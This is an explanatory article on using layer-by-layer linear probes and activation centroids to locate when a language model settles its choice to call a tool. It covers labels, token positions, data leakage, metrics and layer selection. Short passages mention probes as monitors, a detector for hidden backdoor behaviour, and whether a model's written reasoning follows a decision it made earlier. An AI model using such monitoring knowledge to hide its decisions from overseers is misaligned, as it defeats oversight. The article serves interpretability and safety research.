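# Linear probes and activation centroids for locating decisions across a model's layers

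## What it means to find a decision inside a model

Linear probes and activation centroids are two methods for predicting what a neural network will answer or do from the numbers inside it, before its output shows the result. Researchers apply both methods layer by layer to see how far into the computation the outcome becomes predictable. Much of the recent work concerns large language models, the networks behind chat assistants and coding agents, and their frequent choice between answering a request directly and calling a tool such as a web search or a calculator.

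The output alone often cannot show when a model made such a choice. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) asked in *Therefore I am. I Think* whether a model that writes out its reasoning before acting makes its choice during that reasoning or beforehand. The written reasoning would look much the same either way, so they had to look inside the model.

### From text to the next token

Modern large language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The fragments need not mean anything on their own. For each token, the model then looks up a vector, a list of typically several thousand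 numbers that it learned in training. After that it works only with vectors.

The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention brings in information from other places in the text. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sport, and lose the animal features if "baseball" came up earlier. In models that generate text, attention at each position can draw only on that position and earlier ones. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately.

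The attention and MLP parts each compute an update and add it to the vector instead of overwriting it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, expresses this as a sum in which, leaving aside a rescaling step, the vector at any layer equals the starting vector plus all the updates so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, a name that *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) credits to Elhage and colleagues (2021). Each position in the text has its own. Because layers add to the stream, something that an early layer wrote can remain available to a much later one. It can also remain there without any later layer using it, a possibility that matters for much of what follows.

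A hidden state is the vector at one layer and one position. A model with 36 layers that reads a prompt of 500 tokens produces 18,000 of them, so researchers have to choose which ones to examine in each experiment. The model generates its next token from the hidden state at the last position after the last layer. It converts that hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

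### What counts as a decision

A decision here is a variable with a few possible values, such as whether to call a tool, that the model settles before its output shows the result. For example, a model asked where to spend a week in spring might settle on a country early but name it only at the end of a long opening sentence. We use the word "decision" without implying intention or deliberation. Not every choice is settled early. If two tokens have nearly equal probabilities and the model picks between them at random, nothing inside the network determines which one it will pick before it is sampled.

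Tool calling suits this research because it is easy to see in the output. In Qwen3, an open-weight model family, a tool call opens with a special marker token. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, ran Qwen3-8B with its written reasoning switched off, so the first token of the reply, either the marker or ordinary text, showed the decision. They built pairs of coding requests that differed in a single verb, such as "write" and "discuss", and kept the pairs in which changing the verb changed whether the reply opened with the marker. With reasoning switched on, the model writes text between the request and the action, so a decision could exist much longer before it shows in the output.

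The variable in question is the given answer, meaning what the model actually does. It is easily confused with related variables, such as whether the model needs a tool. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured whether the model needed a tool for each question and whether it called one when it could. They counted a tool as needed if the model failed at least once in ten attempts without one. On arithmetic problems, the two measures disagreed in 26.5 to 54.0 percent of cases, depending on the model. Finding the need for a tool in a hidden state is therefore different from finding the decision to call one. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports readouts of the need across six models with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. (AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example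 above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance.) These readouts stayed strong even in cases where the model failed to act on the need.

### Two ways to read a hidden state

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes one hidden state and predicts the decision. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products, and predicts one outcome if the total is high and the other if it is low. To set the weights, a researcher runs the model on many requests, records whether it called a tool on each one, and adjusts the probe's weights, but not the model's, until the totals separate the two groups. The researcher then judges the probe by how well it predicts the decision on requests that were not used to set the weights.

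A centroid is the number-by-number average of a set of hidden states from the same layer and position. The researcher computes one centroid for requests that ended in a tool call and another for requests that ended in a direct answer, then predicts the outcome of a new request from whichever centroid is nearer to its hidden state. This requires no training beyond the averaging. Subtracting one centroid from the other gives the vector between them, called the difference-in-means direction. Esakkiraja and colleagues used probes to predict tool calls and the difference between averages to change them.

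Layer-by-layer probing goes back to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They fitted a separate linear classifier at each of many layers in image-classification networks. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into a thousand classes, the probes' error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 after the last of sixteen blocks, with one tiny increase along the way.

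That fall occurs even though no layer can add information about the photograph. Later layers hold the same information or less, but in a form that a simple classifier can use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a picture of a lion with the raw code of an image file. The code holds more information, but nobody could read it in time to run. Similarly, if a language model always picks its most probable token, the prompt determines the outcome before the first layer runs, but we would not say that the model has already decided. (At a single position, a layer can add information, because attention brings it in from the rest of the prompt.) Here, "readable" means readable by a simple method such as a linear probe, on examples that the probe has not seen, and better than some stated baseline.

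The baseline matters because a probe can be accurate even on an untrained network. Alain and Bengio also probed a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training, when its weights were still random. The probes' error still fell from 8 percent to 2 percent across its layers.

Language researchers had started similar work slightly earlier. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, traces it to 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Belinkov's main criticism is that the probe is trained on vectors taken from an already trained model, and the experiment doesn't examine what the model does with those vectors. A good score therefore shows that a property can be predicted from the vectors but leaves open whether the model relies on it. In one study he reviews, Ravichander and colleagues trained models on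 data in which some property of the sentences never varied, so it could not help with the task, and probes could still learn to predict that property.

Barez and colleagues warn against concluding from low accuracy that a property is absent, since the probe may be too weak to extract it. Belinkov points out that researchers also have to choose the property in advance. A probe for tool calls will detect tool calls, or something correlated with them, and will miss any other decision the model may be making at the same time.

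### Readable, first readable, used

"The model has decided by layer 20" can mean that the decision is readable at layer 20, that it first becomes readable there, or that the model uses the information there to produce its output. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the others, and some papers conflate them.

A request from the experiments of Esakkiraja and colleagues can illustrate all three. A user types "play baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, concludes in its written reasoning that it cannot play songs, and tells the user so without calling the tool. The probe had estimated the probability of a tool call at 0.16.

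Showing that a decision was readable takes many held-out requests and a comparison with cruder methods. One correct prediction is weak evidence, since a coin flip would be right half the time. In When2Call, one of the two benchmarks in the study, a tool call is the correct action in about 57 percent of the test examples, so a rule that always predicts "tool" would match the benchmark's labels more often than not without using any information from the model. Some examples also come with an empty list of tools, and a probe could do well on those by detecting the empty list. Esakkiraja and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.90 before the first token of reasoning in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. These results are far above chance and are good evidence that the decision was readable in the plain sense.

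The claim that the decision first becomes readable at layer 20 requires more evidence. Requests like the Baby Shark one would have to be hard to tell apart from tool-calling requests before layer 20, and easy from then on. Showing this requires applying the same readout to the same examples at every layer, without adjusting the threshold for "readable" to fit the result. Esakkiraja and colleagues probed only about every fourth layer, so even a sharp jump in their scores would locate the onset only to within about four layers. Often there is no sharp jump, and the onset then depends on the threshold. In the ResNet-50 figures from 2016, the onset is at the sixth block with an error threshold of 0.8, and at the fourteenth with a threshold of 0.5.

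The onset also depends on which token position is recorded. Gong and colleagues found that the request verb's influence sits at the verb's own position in earlier layers and moves to the last position of the prompt in later ones. Recording only the last position will therefore give a late onset, while recording the verb's position may give one that is far too early. In those prompt pairs the verb and the decision always go together, so a probe at the verb's position could score perfectly at the first layer just by recognising the verb, which few people would call finding the decision.

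Reading a decision from a model's hidden state cannot show that the model uses it. In the baby Shark example, testing whether the state behind the 0.16 helped cause the refusal requires changing the hidden state while keeping the prompt fixed, then checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted. When Esakkiraja and colleagues added a multiple of their difference-in-means direction, the model generated reasoning in favour of a tool call and set the volume to 100. A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, which makes it hard to attribute the effect to disturbance alone.

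The flip supports the claim that the model uses this state, but it does not show that the model relied on the state just before beginning to reason, because the team kept adding the vector while the model read the prompt and while it wrote. In each held-out "discuss" request, Gong and colleagues replaced only the hidden state at layer 24 and the last position of the prompt with the state from the matching "write" request. The model then opened a tool call every time, which ties the effect to that layer and position.

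*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) treats "knowledge present" and "routed into the decision" as distinct conditions and tests each separately. How much evidence is needed depends on the purpose. For a monitor that only has to raise an alarm, readability is enough, as long as the readout keeps working on the requests the monitor will meet. Barez and colleagues, for example, describe a detector for hidden backdoor behaviour that projects hidden states onto a difference between two averages, and it reached an AUROC above 0.99. Someone who wants to argue that a model's written reasoning came after its decision also needs evidence that the model uses the information.

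## Choosing the decision to look for and recording the hidden states

Before fitting anything, a researcher has to choose an outcome to predict, the hidden states to record and the examples to run. These choices matter because a probe usually picks up some pattern that correlates with the label, and the score alone isn't enough to identify which one.

### Which answer is the label?

When a model reads a program and judges whether it works, the given answer is the model's verdict, and the correct answer is whether the program really works. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) recorded the hidden state at the last token of such a judging prompt, then fitted one probe to whether the program worked and another to whether the verdict was right. Neither label is the verdict itself. If a model approved every program, its verdict would be right exactly when the program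 worked, so both probes would learn the same thing. There would also be no decision to find, because the verdict would never vary.

For tool use, another possible label is whether the model needs the tool. Cheng and colleagues fitted two probes to the same hidden states, one for need and one for action, meaning whether the model calls the tool. They tested two Qwen3 models and two Llama models on 4,000 generated arithmetic problems with a calculator available, and on the 817 factual questions of TruthfulQA with a search tool. The need label again came from ten attempts without the tool. The action label came from one run with the tool, in which the model always picked its most probable token to remove randomness.

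On arithmetic, the two labels had little to do with each other. The last column below follows from the counts in the other three.

| Model | Needed the calculator | Called it | Needed and called it | Correlation of need and call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 578 | 1,964 | 438 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-4B | 834 | 734 | 253 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,623 | 754 | 419 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,085 | 1,126 | 526 | −0.07 |

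Qwen3-8B called the calculator more than three times as often as it needed to. Llama-3.2-3B called it on 25 percent of the problems it needed help with and 31 percent of those it didn't. The share of arithmetic problems labeled as needing a tool depends on how strict the test is, averaging 26.2 percent with five attempts per problem and 34.7 percent with fifteen.

### Two probes on the same states

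Cheng and colleagues trained both probes at every layer and at each of the last 20 tokens of the question, and tested them on a held-out 30 percent of the questions. They scored the probes with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between predicted and actual labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

The call probes passed an MCC of 0.4 over broad regions in nearly every model, most strongly in late layers near the end of the question. The need probes passed 0.4 in many middle and late layers on arithmetic, but on TruthfulQA only in smaller patches, mainly at the last few tokens in the Llama models. The pattern was similar in Llama-3.1-70B, where the team probed all 80 layers at the last five tokens. The call probe reached 0.4 at about 99 percent of these layer and token combinations on arithmetic and 90 percent on TruthfulQA, compared with 86 percent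 and just under 40 percent for the need probe.

The team then measured the cosine between the two probes' weight vectors, which is near 1 when the probes weigh the hidden state in almost the same way and near 0 when the vectors are at right angles. In the two Qwen models on arithmetic, the cosine was fairly high at some middle layers but fell close to zero in the late layers of the last token, from which the model produces its reply. In the 70B model, the cosine at the last token and last layer was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA. Cheng and colleagues conclude that models often recognise that they need a tool without acting on it, which they call a knowing-doing gap.

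The angle is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Need and call barely correlate, so probes fitted to them would probably be far from parallel whatever the model does inside. Two probes can also make similar predictions when their weight vectors are at right angles. For example, probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) will rank examples almost identically if hidden states vary mostly in their first number. The fall from the middle layers to the late ones is more interesting, since the labels are the same at every layer. But the directions in which hidden states vary also change between layers, which could change the angle too.

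Cheng and colleagues also tried to locate the failure example by example, in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They treated the need probe's output at the last token and layer as the model's belief. In by far the largest group of errors, this "belief" was right but the action didn't match it. However, they had fitted the probe to the need label, so a perfect probe would put every mismatch between need and action in this group, even if the model never formed any such belief. On arithmetic, a probe could do well using just the length of the expression and the size of the numbers. Cheng and colleagues suggest that need is easier to read in arithmetic because the difficulty is visible in the problem's surface form.

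Pushing hidden states along the call probe's direction corrected between 66 and 100 percent of mismatched actions. The researchers ran no equivalent test for need, because no output directly shows whether the model believes it needs a tool. They describe the need result as correlational.

The need probe can still be useful. When the team forced Qwen3-8B to follow it on held-out arithmetic problems, mismatches fell from 41.6 to 9.4 percent. Never calling the calculator would be wrong on only about 14 percent of these problems, so much of this gain doesn't require a probe. For Llama-3.1-8B, mismatches fell from 37.8 to 14.8 percent, while never calling would be wrong about 41 percent of the time, so the probe contributed a lot.

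*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* uses a need probe in a similar way. The team built a benchmark of tasks at three levels of difficulty and labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed it without one. Their method, Probe&Prefill, reads the hidden states at the last prompt token and starts the model's reply with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool". With Qwen3-4B, this cut tool calls by 38 percent, while accuracy fell from 89.2 to 88.5 percent.

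Difficulty may also explain part of this readout. Among the medium tasks alone, where the difficulty level can't help, AUROC was 0.83 to 0.91, compared with 0.89 to 0.96 overall. The team also trained a probe only to separate easy tasks from hard ones. At one setting, the need probe gave higher accuracy than this difficulty probe with slightly fewer tool calls. The team says this doesn't establish that the need probe is independent of surface cues to difficulty.

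That hardly matters for saving unnecessary calls. For finding the decision, the label has to be the answer the model gave, but recording the other labels helps too. In 1,666 of the 4,000 arithmetic problems, whether Qwen3-8B made a call didn't match whether a call was needed. A probe meant to predict calls would get most of these wrong if it had learned to predict need instead.

The label should also come from the same prompt as the hidden state. When Cheng and colleagues first asked Qwen3-8B whether it needed a tool and then had it solve the problem, its tool use changed on 49 percent of the arithmetic problems. Pairing hidden states from one of these prompts with actions from the other would mix two different decisions.

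### Position

Attention can't look ahead, so a hidden state's position limits what it can contain. In a multiple-choice question about the capital of France, a hidden state at the end of the question but before the options can contain "Paris" but not "B", because the text matching letters to cities comes later. At the end of the options it can contain both. A researcher who uses the letter as the label will therefore find a later onset than one who uses the city, even if the model settled on Paris straight away.

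Researchers usually record the hidden state at the last prompt token, where the reply starts. In a chat model, this position normally holds the same formatting marker in every prompt, so a probe can't succeed by recognising the word there. However, the information may have come from elsewhere, as it did in the one-verb pairs of Gong and colleagues. Researchers can also record hidden states during a model's reasoning, although the text may already mention the choice by then.

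Some studies average hidden states over many tokens. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) includes token-averaged states from layer 14 in a detector for wrong answers. Averaging is reasonable when the aim is only to flag an answer, but it discards which token a signal came from and can hide a real difference. If the hidden states for two outcomes differ only at the last of 500 tokens, averaging shrinks that difference to 1/500 of its size.

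### Layers and normalisation

Joining layers together causes a similar problem, because the joint probe's score can't show at which layer the need became readable. The Probe&Prefill probe takes in the hidden states of all layers at once and reached an AUROC of 0.957 for Qwen3-14B, compared with 0.920 from the middle layer alone and 0.929 from the last.

Layer numbers also need care because Hugging Face's library, which many researchers use to run these models, returns the starting vector as entry 0, so a model with 28 layers gives 29 entries. The last entry may also be on a different scale. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) found that the version of the library it used applied the model's final normalisation step before returning the last entry. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average length of the hidden state fell from 393 at layer 27 to 273 at layer 28.

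This normalisation step divides each hidden state by the typical magnitude of its numbers, then multiplies each number by a learned weight. A linear probe can compensate for the learned weights because they are the same for every example. It can't undo the division, which differs between examples and removes any information in the vector's length. Both operations change distances to centroids. Yen's probe scored highest at layer 28, so the rescaling may account for some of the jump there. To compare the last layer fairly with the others, a researcher has to capture its hidden state before this step.

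Formatting errors can also change the hidden states without any visible sign. For Mistral-7B, Yen's software added a second beginning-of-text token because the chat template had already inserted one. With the duplicate, the probe's AUROC was 0.534, close to chance. Removing it changed both the score and the layer that the selection procedure picked.

### Choosing the examples

Accuracy is not very informative when one outcome is rare. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers copied hidden states from a run with written reasoning into a run without it, and used a probe to predict whether this would recover the right answer. Copying recovered the answer for 17 percent of the states in Llama 3.1 8B, so a probe that always predicted failure would be 83 percent accurate. The researchers trained the probe on equal numbers of successes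 and failures and reported AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common each outcome is.

Making the two groups equal in size doesn't help if they also differ in some other way. If all the tool calls come from arithmetic questions and all the direct answers from geography questions, a probe can separate the groups by topic alone.

Yen ran into this problem with short biographies. Some contained an altered year and others used vague wording. Qwen2.5-7B had to split each into separate claims. Yen wanted to compare claims that contradicted the biography with claims that added unsupported details, but 157 of the 158 claims with added details came from the vague biographies. A probe trained to tell the two kinds of biography apart had an AUROC of 1.00 at every layer, so success at separating the two kinds of claim would show very little. Yen's better comparison used only biographies with an altered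 year, all under the same instruction. It compared 108 claims in which the model restored the true year with 62 in which it copied the altered one.

Minimal pairs, such as the one-verb requests of Gong and colleagues, apply this control more strictly. The two prompts match in topic, length and format, so none of these can explain a successful readout. Minimal pairs can also make a weak signal easier to find. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a probe built from minimal pairs read a digit with a score of 0.87 to 0.92 using only a quarter of the training templates. A standard probe scored 0.15 to 0.18 for the digit even at the final layer of a Qwen model.

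The remaining weakness is that a probe can learn to recognise the changed word itself. One remedy is to reverse the roles of the items. *Before the Choice* (2026) describes pairs of small worlds with two possible next steps on a path that the model did not take. In one world, the first step leads towards a reward and the second to a dead end; in the other, the roles are reversed. The available labels and the model's chosen action are the same in both worlds, so a probe that always favours the same step will be right in only one of them.

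Varying the phrasing helps separate the decision from the wording. If "write" leads to a tool call and "discuss" doesn't, a researcher can add prompts with "draft", "produce", "explain" and "comment on", and test the probe on verbs that weren't in its training data. They still have to record what the model does with each new phrasing, since a similar meaning doesn't guarantee the same action.

### Keeping near-duplicates together

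Suppose a dataset contains four differently worded questions about each of 50 people. The model searches the web when asked about 25 of them, whatever the wording, and answers directly about the other 25. Even if the hidden state identifies the person but contains nothing about the decision, a linear probe can memorise which people go with which outcome, because with thousands of weights it can fit almost any labelling of 50 distinct people.

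Suppose we put each question in the test set at random, with a one in five chance. For any test question, the probability that the other three questions about the same person are also in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. In the remaining 99.2 percent of cases, the probe was trained on at least one question about that person and gets the answer right. It is right half the time on the rest by chance, so it scores 99.6 percent overall. If we keep all four questions about a person on the same side of the split, it scores about 50 percent.

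Real effects are smaller but still large. Tong and colleagues tested this on ScientistQA, a dataset with several questions about each person. They trained a small neural network, not a linear probe, to predict from Llama's hidden states whether the model's answer was correct. AUROC was 0.808 when they split the questions at random and 0.626 when they split them by person. The gaps for Mistral and Qwen were also about 0.2. They note that the random splits used single held-out sets while the person splits used five-fold cross-validation, so having the same people in the training and test sets may not explain the whole gap.

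Leakage can also push a score down. Yen's data contained pairs of near-identical examples with opposite labels. A random split often put one in the training set and its partner in the test set, and the probe tended to give the test example its partner's label. Accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, well below chance, and rose to 0.56 when Yen kept the pairs together. Minimal pairs create the same problem, so both members of a pair have to go on the same side of the split.

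What counts as a near-duplicate depends on the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* took many hidden states from each reasoning text, so it kept all the states from one question together. The Probe&Prefill paper went further and trained a probe on three of the five kinds of task in each category, then tested it on all five. Its results were close to those of a probe trained on all five kinds.

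### How many examples?

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, found that common probing datasets ranged from hundreds of examples to more than 100,000, with no agreed way to choose a size. They proposed first running a small pilot to measure the difference in accuracy between two setups, such as two models. A researcher then collects enough training data to bring the possible error of each probe below half that difference, so that the better setup should still score higher.

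They estimate the error with a bound from learning theory, √(2 ln(2F/δ) / n), where n is the number of training examples, F is the number of different probes that training could produce, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, they calculate that an error of 0.05 requires about 40,000 examples.

This calculation appears to contain a mistake. Zhu and colleagues assume that each of the 4,097 weights can take 2³² values, and they set F to 2³² times the number of weights. But the number of possible combinations is 2³² raised to the power of 4,097. With that value for F, the error bound is about 1.7 even with 65,536 examples, which is useless because accuracies can't differ by more than 1.

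Their simulations support the method better. They repeatedly drew test sets and checked how often a statistical test detected the difference between two setups. At the recommended sizes, the test detected it more than 80 percent of the time in every case study.

In practice, a strong signal can show up with far less data. Probe&Prefill trained probes on 90 examples and got AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89 across six models. Most of the improvement from 90 to the full 900 examples came in the first half of the data. Plotting AUROC against the number of training examples in a pilot is probably more informative than the bound.

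The size of the test set has to be calculated separately, because it determines the margin of error. An accuracy of 80 percent has a margin of about 8 points on 100 independent questions and about 2.5 points on 1,000. Differences of a point or two between neighbouring layers may therefore be noise, although comparing the layers on the same questions reduces that noise. If the 1,000 questions are about only 50 people, and the model responds the same way to every question about the same person, the margin is closer to that for 50 questions, or about 11 points.

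## Training a linear probe at every layer

Suppose a researcher has the outcomes of 1,000 requests and the hidden state for each request at each of a model's 32 layers. If each hidden state has 4,096 components, the data for each layer form a table with 1,000 rows and 4,096 columns. The researcher trains a separate linear classifier on each table to predict the same outcomes, using the same procedure each time, so that only the layer differs.

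### Fitting the probe

The researcher first divides the requests into training, validation and test sets, keeping near-duplicates in the same set. Li and Subramani (2025) used 70, 10 and 20 percent of their data for these sets in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, a study of how 25 language models represent words.

The next step is to standardise each component by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Both numbers come from the training set alone and apply unchanged to the other two sets, so the test requests don't affect the fitting.

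Logistic regression then turns a weighted sum of the components into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the standardised hidden state, w holds one weight per component, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A total of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5, and 2 becomes 0.88.

Training looks for the w and b that make this loss as small as possible:

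L = −(1/n) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

The label yᵢ is 1 if request i ended in a tool call and 0 if it didn't. The first part, the cross-entropy, penalizes the probe more when it gave a lower probability to what actually happened. The penalty is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01, so confident mistakes dominate. Cheng and colleagues trained their need probes on the cross-entropy alone.

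The second part is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. This penalty is the reason for standardising, because a component with tiny values needs a large weight to have any effect, and the penalty would otherwise suppress it just for its scale. To choose λ, the researcher fits the probe with several values spanning a few orders of magnitude and keeps the value that performs best on the validation set. The researcher uses the test set only once, at the end.

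If the model can search the web, use a calculator or answer directly, the probe needs a weight vector and a constant for each of the three outcomes. It computes three totals and converts them to probabilities with the softmax function:

pₖ = exp(wₖ·h + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·h + bⱼ)

The loss is again the average of −log p for the outcome that occurred, plus the penalty. With two outcomes, the formula for p reduces to the sigmoid.

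Li and Subramani had thousands of possible labels, one for each dictionary word, and used ridge regression instead. Its weights come from a single formula, W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY, where X holds the training states and Y holds the labels as zeros and ones. The probe predicts the label with the highest score. The method is fast, but the scores aren't probabilities.

### Accuracy, AUROC or MCC?

If a probe correctly classifies 80 percent of tool calls and 80 percent of direct answers, its accuracy is 80 percent however common tool calls are. Its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0.60 when half the requests end in tool calls, but 0.41 when only a tenth do. In the second case, only 31 percent of the tool calls it predicts are real. The AUROC is the same in both cases because it compares the probe's scores for one random example of each outcome.

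The MCC comes from the counts of true and false positives (TP, FP) and true and false negatives (TN, FN):

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN))

Statisticians disagree about which measure should be standard. Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, point out that a classifier gets a high MCC only if it catches most positives and most negatives, and is right most of the time when it predicts either one. AUROC doesn't measure how often the predictions are right. *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation* lists advantages of AUROC, including that it needs no threshold and doesn't depend on how common each outcome is.

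AUROC is usually the better metric for comparing layers, because a badly placed threshold at one layer can greatly lower the accuracy and MCC there even if the hidden states separate the outcomes perfectly. A monitor that has to raise an alarm needs a threshold, so its designer should set one on validation data and report the MCC. Accuracy is fine when the outcomes are balanced or when there are more than two, as long as the score for always guessing the most common outcome is reported with it.

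AUROC still depends on the kind of examples in the test set. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) describes an auditor who probes a model for gender. The AUROC is 1.0 on pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", but 0.70 on realistic text, where about seven in ten sentences have no gender marker. Even a perfect detector would reach only about 0.76 on that text. If it ranks unmarked sentences between the marked sentences of the two groups, it orders a pair correctly whenever at least one sentence is marked, which happens 51 percent of the time, and is right half the time on the rest, giving 0.51 + 0.49/2. A probe that scores perfectly on requests differing in one verb could also do much worse on everyday requests, most of which don't contain that kind of verb.

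### Why training accuracy proves nothing

A linear probe can fit any labels if the activation vectors have enough components. On a sheet of paper, a straight line can split three points in every possible way, unless they lie in a row. In d dimensions, a hyperplane can do the same for d+1 points in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four in a plane, and so on.

To see why, we can require the probe's total to be exactly +1 for every tool call and −1 for every direct answer. Each example then gives one linear equation in d+1 unknowns, the d weights and the constant b. If the points are in general position, up to d+1 such equations always have a solution, whatever the labels.

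With 4,096 components, 500 examples are far below the limit of 4,097. An unpenalised probe would get all 500 right even if their labels were assigned by coin flips, but it would be right only half the time on new examples. Even with more than 4,097 examples, a probe can often still fit random labels. By a counting theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965, it could separate 8,000 points in general position with coin-flip labels about 98 percent of the time.

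When a probe separates the training data perfectly, making all its weights ten times larger lowers the cross-entropy further, so without a penalty the weights would grow without limit. The penalty gives the loss a single lowest point.

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave Qwen3-4B 444 programming tasks and used the hidden state at the last prompt token to predict whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests. Each training set had about 355 tasks and each hidden state had 2,560 components, so a linear probe on the full states could fit any labelling of the training tasks. He compressed the standardised states to the directions that held 95 percent of their variance, then fitted a penalised logistic regression, which reached an AUROC of 0.881 on held-out tasks. A probe can evidently learn something real from few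 examples in many dimensions, but only the held-out score can show it. The setting that won most often used the strongest of the five penalties he tried, so a stronger one might have done better.

Hai and Li prove a bound on the gap between a linear probe's training error and its true error. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, so halving it takes four times as many examples. They also give the standard deviation of AUROC when the hidden states contain no signal, which is √((a + b + 1) / (12ab)) for a test set with a positives and b negatives. With 50 of each, this is 0.058. An AUROC of 0.55 on such a test set is therefore compatible with either no signal or a modest one, and Hai and Li recommend calling the test underpowered in that case.

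### The cost of picking the best layer

If a researcher uses the test data to pick the best layer, that layer's test accuracy tends to be too high. Suppose the test set has 200 requests, half of which lead to tool calls, and none of the model's 32 layers contains any information about the outcome. Each layer's accuracy then varies around 50 percent with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points. If the layers' scores are independent, the highest of the 32 will average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, which is 0.5 + 2.07 × 0.035, or about 57 percent.

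A single layer chosen in advance would reach 57 percent by luck only about 3 percent of the time, so that accuracy at the best layer can easily be mistaken for a weak but real finding. Searching over more places raises the best accuracy expected by chance. With 20 token positions at each of the 32 layers, the best of the 640 probes should reach about 61 percent.

A model's layers aren't independent. Each one adds an update to the same residual stream, so probes at neighbouring layers tend to get the same requests right by luck, and probing 32 layers amounts to far fewer than 32 separate tries. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probed twelve layers per model and compared the peak score with the score at a layer chosen on other data. The peak overstated accuracy by only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. The problem is most serious with small test sets and weak signals,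 which is also when researchers are most tempted to search for a good layer.

The remedy is to treat the layer like the penalty: choose it on validation data, then score that one layer on the test set. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compared all 32 layers of a model by cross-validation within the training data and took the earliest layer with the highest AUROC. (Cross-validation splits the data into, say, five parts, trains on four, scores on the fifth, and rotates.)

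When data are too scarce for a separate validation set, researchers can use nested cross-validation. Di Cicco set aside a fifth of his tasks for testing and ran five-fold cross-validation on the rest to compare every combination of layer and penalty. He then refitted the probe with the best combination on all the other tasks and scored it once on the test tasks. He repeated this with 50 random splits and averaged the scores.

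That average describes the whole procedure, not any particular layer. Di Cicco probed only layers 29 to 36. Layer 30 scored best in 16 of the 50 splits, layer 29 in 13, layer 33 in 8, and every other layer in at least two. The layers' average cross-validation scores all fell between 0.873 and 0.878. These results are good evidence that the upper layers contain a readable signal, but hardly any evidence that layer 30 is better than the others. A study of where a decision becomes readable should report the held-out score at every layer, with margins of error, instead of naming the best layer.

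### Linear or nonlinear?

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations. A nonlinear probe, usually an MLP with one hidden layer, tests whether a little more computation could recover the outcome. If only the nonlinear probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but a weighted sum cannot recover it.

Li and Subramani call the difference in accuracy between linear and MLP probes the linear separability gap. They probed for a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") and for its grammatical form, such as past tense. Linear accuracy for the dictionary form started between 0.8 and 1.0 and fell towards the last layers, in one model from 0.9 to 0.3. MLP accuracy fell much less. For the grammatical form, both kinds of probe stayed between 0.9 and 1.0 throughout. A drop in linear accuracy in late layers can therefore mean that the model has recoded the information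 rather than lost it.

Researchers settled on linear probes mainly because a powerful nonlinear probe can compute the decision itself instead of reading it from the hidden states. In the extreme case, a probe as large as the model could take the first layer's hidden states for the whole prompt and run a copy of the remaining layers, so its success would not show what the model had computed by that layer. Linear probes are also quick to fit at every layer, and their weights give a direction that researchers can later add to a hidden state or remove from it. Nonlinear probes don't always score higher, either. Random forests, which average many decision trees, reached only 0.65 to 0.90 on grammatical form. Even linear probes can memorise, and a later section covers the control tasks that check for this.

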